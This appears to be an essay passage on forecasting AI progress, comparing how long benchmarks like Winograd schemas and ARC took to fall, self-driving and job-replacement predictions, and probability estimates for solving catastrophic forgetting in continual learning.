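In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense. One question uses the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large" and asks what is too large. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so a program can't succeed by always picking the nearest noun. Levesque called these pairs of sentences Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains an early example.

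Guessing on the Winograd Schema Challenge gives a score of 50 percent. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues write in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that people should score close to 100 percent, and that an AI can't claim human-level ability until it does too. Two of them had helped Levesque develop the test.

At a Winograd schema contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result to 2018, at 57.1 percent. The best score then rose to 72.5 percent in May 2019 and 90.1 percent that November. The gap took nine years to close, but nearly all the progress came in the last two. A forecaster in 2017 would have had almost no progress to extrapolate from, much like forecasters of memory consolidation now.

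It is debatable whether the gap closed at all. A score of 90 percent isn't very close to 100, and Kocijan and colleagues conclude that solving the schemas didn't show common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in a February 2011 email that the test would inspire clever brute-force methods that involved no understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably crack it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

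The same could happen with memory. A model might get nearly full marks on Continual Learning Bench and still be unable to learn the job of Patel's video editor.

### Five years for one test, 37 and counting for forgetting

François Chollet published the first ARC test, a set of small grid puzzles, in 2019. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. A later competition set 85 percent as the score for its main prize. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent, though it used far more computing power than the competition allowed. By July 2026, ARC Prize had verified a score of 97.5 percent for Claude Opus 5. So the gap took five years to close if 85 percent with any amount of computing power is enough, and almost seven by a stricter standard.

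Researchers have no agreed standard for when catastrophic forgetting is solved. A reasonable one would be that a model of the size people use can train on new material for a year with no measurable loss of its old abilities. No published method has met that standard in the 37 years since McCloskey and Cohen described the problem.

| Gap | Described | What counts as closing it | Years open |
|---|---|---|---|
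| Winograd schemas | 2010 | 90 percent correct | 9 |
| First ARC test | 2019 | 85 percent correct, at any cost | 5 |
| Catastrophic forgetting | 1989 | A year of new training without measurable loss | 37 so far |

The two tests make ten years look like more than enough time. They are a biased sample, though, because researchers tend to build tests that are hard but within reach. Averaging only the closed gaps also leaves out the slowest ones. Including forgetting as 37 years wouldn't fix this, because that gap is still open and 37 years is only a minimum.

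Lists of historic AI problems are also biased in the other direction. Gaps that close quickly often don't last long enough to become famous, so the lists rarely include them. Reasoning, which Amodei used as a precedent for continual learning, is one such gap.

### Driverless cars

Learning a job is a bigger goal than passing a test, so forecasts about whole jobs may be a better guide. Self-driving has the longest record, and it shaped Karpathy's intuitions. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that could drive itself on roads in 1986. In 2004, the American defence research agency DARPA held a 150-mile driverless race through the Mojave Desert, and the best vehicle covered just over seven miles. Ten years later, Karpathy took his faultless ride in an early Waymo car.

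Company leaders promised self-driving cars much too early. In October 2015 Elon Musk said Tesla would have a fully autonomous car in about three years. In 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviews 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

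Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has graded his own forecasts every year since 2018, made the opposite mistake. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo had what looked like such a service in San Francisco by 2024, eight years before his earliest date. Brooks doesn't fully concede the point, because Waymo's cars can call on remote staff for help. His good record is less impressive than it looks, because most of his forecasts are of the form "no earlier than", which can only fail if something happens too soon.

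Karpathy's objection about remote staff also matters for agents. He told Patel that the companies hadn't really removed the driver but had moved people "to somewhere where you can't see them". During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff so many requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights that some cars waited too long and blocked intersections.

Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives figures from the state regulator for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo's remote team helped stopped cars 161,824 times over 33.3 million miles:

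33.3 million ÷ 161,824 ≈ 206 miles per stop

That is about four stops per 100 rides. In January, Brooks had written that people believed the cars needed help every few miles. The regulator may not count requests from cars that keep moving, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, one remote worker can evidently look after many cars, instead of each car needing its own driver.

*Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo operated in 15 American cities by October 2026. It provided 15 million rides in 2025. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* puts Uber's total for that year at about 13.5 billion trips, or 900 for every Waymo ride, although Uber works in far more places. Tesla now runs cars without a supervisor in eight cities in Texas and Florida. By October they had driven only about 3.3 million miles unsupervised, a tenth of what Waymo drove in California in one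 quarter.

The economics are still poor. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California that quarter had no passenger. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million, though the division also includes other businesses.

Waymo's growth also shows how quickly a trend can change. Weekly rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling about every six and a half months. But Hubbard finds that weekly rides in California in September were only about 8 percent above their April peak.

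The San Francisco self-driving service came 38 years after the 1986 truck and ten years after Karpathy's ride. By Karpathy's own standard, which is self-driving at such a scale that people don't need a driving licence, the work is still unfinished. The ten-year figure fits his estimate for agents, but it starts from a demonstration that already worked. As of late 2026, nobody has demonstrated a model that learns a job over months and keeps what it learned.

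### Radiologists and programmers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton's remark combined a claim about performance with a claim about jobs. Software could become better than radiologists at reading many kinds of scan, and hospitals would still need someone to choose the right scan, discuss the result with other doctors and take responsibility for it.

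Dario Amodei's coding forecast came closer. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Anthropic's post *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, 14 months after the forecast. The figure is self-reported. Anthropic also has every reason to use the technology, so the share across all programmers was presumably lower. Amodei's date was too early by a factor of at least two if he meant Anthropic, and by more if he meant all programmers.

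But the share at Anthropic had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Someone who predicted in March 2025 that this change would take ten years would have been much further off than Amodei. His forecast was also about writing code, which is only part of a programmer's job. People still decide what the code should do and check much of it.

These cases give some support to the idea that test scores come earlier than forecasters expect and full replacement comes later. Musk's forecasts for Tesla show a similar pattern. In October 2014 he said that Teslas would be able to steer themselves on highways the next year, and Tesla released that feature in October 2015. The car that needs no driver anywhere was years behind his forecasts.

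However, the pattern may depend as much on who made the forecasts as on what they were forecasting. The executives who promised driverless cars were selling them, and Amodei sells Claude. The test-score forecasts that proved too low came mostly from outsiders with nothing to sell. Brooks, who is sceptical of the industry's promises, gave too late a date in a whole-job forecast, and respondents to the 2025 survey greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue, which depends on customers using the technology. Both cases suggest trusting sellers' dates less without assuming that every practical use will arrive later than forecast.

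Using a model in a job also involves delays unrelated to the model itself. Karpathy mentioned law, insurance and public attitudes, and asked what the equivalent would be of people putting a traffic cone on a Waymo. A company might have an agent that learns well and still spend a year deciding who is liable for what it has learned.

### Two estimates for catastrophic forgetting

Another approach is to ignore the details of a problem and consider only how long it has gone unsolved. Suppose we are looking at catastrophic forgetting at a random moment between its description in 1989 and its eventual solution. The fraction of that period that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

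If the solution arrives exactly ten years from now, the problem will have lasted 47 years, and the fraction behind us today is 37/47. If it arrives sooner, the fraction is larger. So the chance of a solution within ten years is:

1 − 37/47 = 10/47 ≈ 21 percent

On this calendar estimate, a solution is as likely as not within another 37 years, or by 2063.

Years don't solve problems, though, and far more people work on neural networks now than in 1989. The same argument works with research effort in place of years. Suppose that the total effort ever spent on forgetting doubles every two years. In ten years it doubles five times and reaches 32 times today's total. A solution arrives within that time unless today's effort is less than 1/32 of what the problem requires, so the chance is:

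1 − 1/32 = 31/32 ≈ 97 percent

This effort estimate makes a solution as likely as not within two years. The difference between the two results comes entirely from how fast total effort grows:

| Total effort doubles every | Total in ten years | Chance of a solution within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 32 times today's | 97% |
| 5 years | 4 times | 75% |
| 10 years | 2 times | 50% |
| 20 years | 1.4 times | 29% |

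If researchers did the same amount of work every year, the total would grow only from 37 units to 47, and the effort estimate would also be 21 percent.

Both estimates assume that a solution exists and that nothing is special about the present. The calendar estimate also depends on when the problem is taken to have begun. If the problem that matters is forgetting in language models used by the public, it began with ChatGPT in late 2022. It would then be four years old, and the chance of a solution within ten years would be 10/14, or 71 percent. The effort estimate also assumes that the growth will continue for a decade and that each unit of effort is as useful as the last. If useful progress rises only with the square root of effort, 32 times the effort yields about 5.7 times the progress, and the estimate falls from 97 percent to 82 percent.

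The past is a useful check on the effort estimate. It implies a 50 percent chance of a solution with every doubling. If total effort had doubled every two years since 1990, the problem would have survived 18 doublings:

(1/2)¹⁸ = 1 in 262,144

By the calendar estimate, the chance of the problem going unsolved from the first year to the 37th is 1 in 37. That isn't surprising, since we are discussing this problem because it is old. By the effort estimate, the chance is 1 in 262,144 if effort doubled that fast for the whole period. The problem's age can't explain odds that small, so effort can't have been doubling that fast throughout with equally useful results. But if the rapid growth started only around 2016, the problem has survived five doublings, a chance of 1 in 32, and the effort estimate is still plausible.

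A history of research on forgetting would help to choose between them. It would count the people, papers and computing power devoted to the problem each year since 1989, including unpublished work at AI companies. A long flat period followed by a steep recent rise would support the effort estimate. Steady rapid growth from the start would count against it, and so would a finding that each doubling of effort now reduces forgetting by less than the one before. Growth in total AI spending isn't enough to show that effort on forgetting has risen, because most of that money pays for larger models and more users.

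Without such a history, 21 percent seems too low because it doesn't account for the field's enormous growth, and 97 percent seems too high because it depends on that growth continuing and staying equally productive, which leaves a wide range. A practical remedy could also arrive without a full solution, just as Waymo opened to the public while its cars still needed occasional help.

### What a decade averages

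Karpathy reached a decade by averaging out his own experience. He didn't adopt the range of 5 to 50 years in Patel's question, and it doesn't produce a decade in any obvious way. The midpoint between 5 and 50 is 27.5 years. With waiting times it often makes more sense to treat each doubling as equally likely, so that 5 to 10 years gets the same probability as 10 to 20. The middle is then:

√(5 × 50) ≈ 16 years

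On that basis, the chance of arrival within ten years is only 30 percent. For the middle to be ten years, a range that ends at 50 has to begin at 2, since √(2 × 50) = 10. That range implies about a 28 percent chance of arrival in less than five years and the same chance of it taking more than twenty. Amodei's dates and Patel's old ones would both fall well within it.

Rounding also hides some of the uncertainty. People usually give long waits as 5, 10 or 20 years, so someone whose middle estimate is 7 or 14 years will probably say "about a decade". Counting from October 2025, "about a decade" could mean any year from 2032 to 2039.

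A single number also doesn't show the difference in definitions that Willison noticed. In his response to the interview, Mowshowitz suggested that 2026 might be the real year of the agent, with a much bigger impact in 2027 and a still bigger one in 2028.

The estimates for catastrophic forgetting show how uncertainty alone can produce a middling figure. One assumption gives an even chance of a solution within 37 years, and the other gives an even chance within two. A forecaster who weights them equally gets a median of about six years, although neither assumption supports that figure by itself. Each also gives only about a 17 percent chance of a solution between 5 and 15 years from now, the period around Karpathy's estimate.
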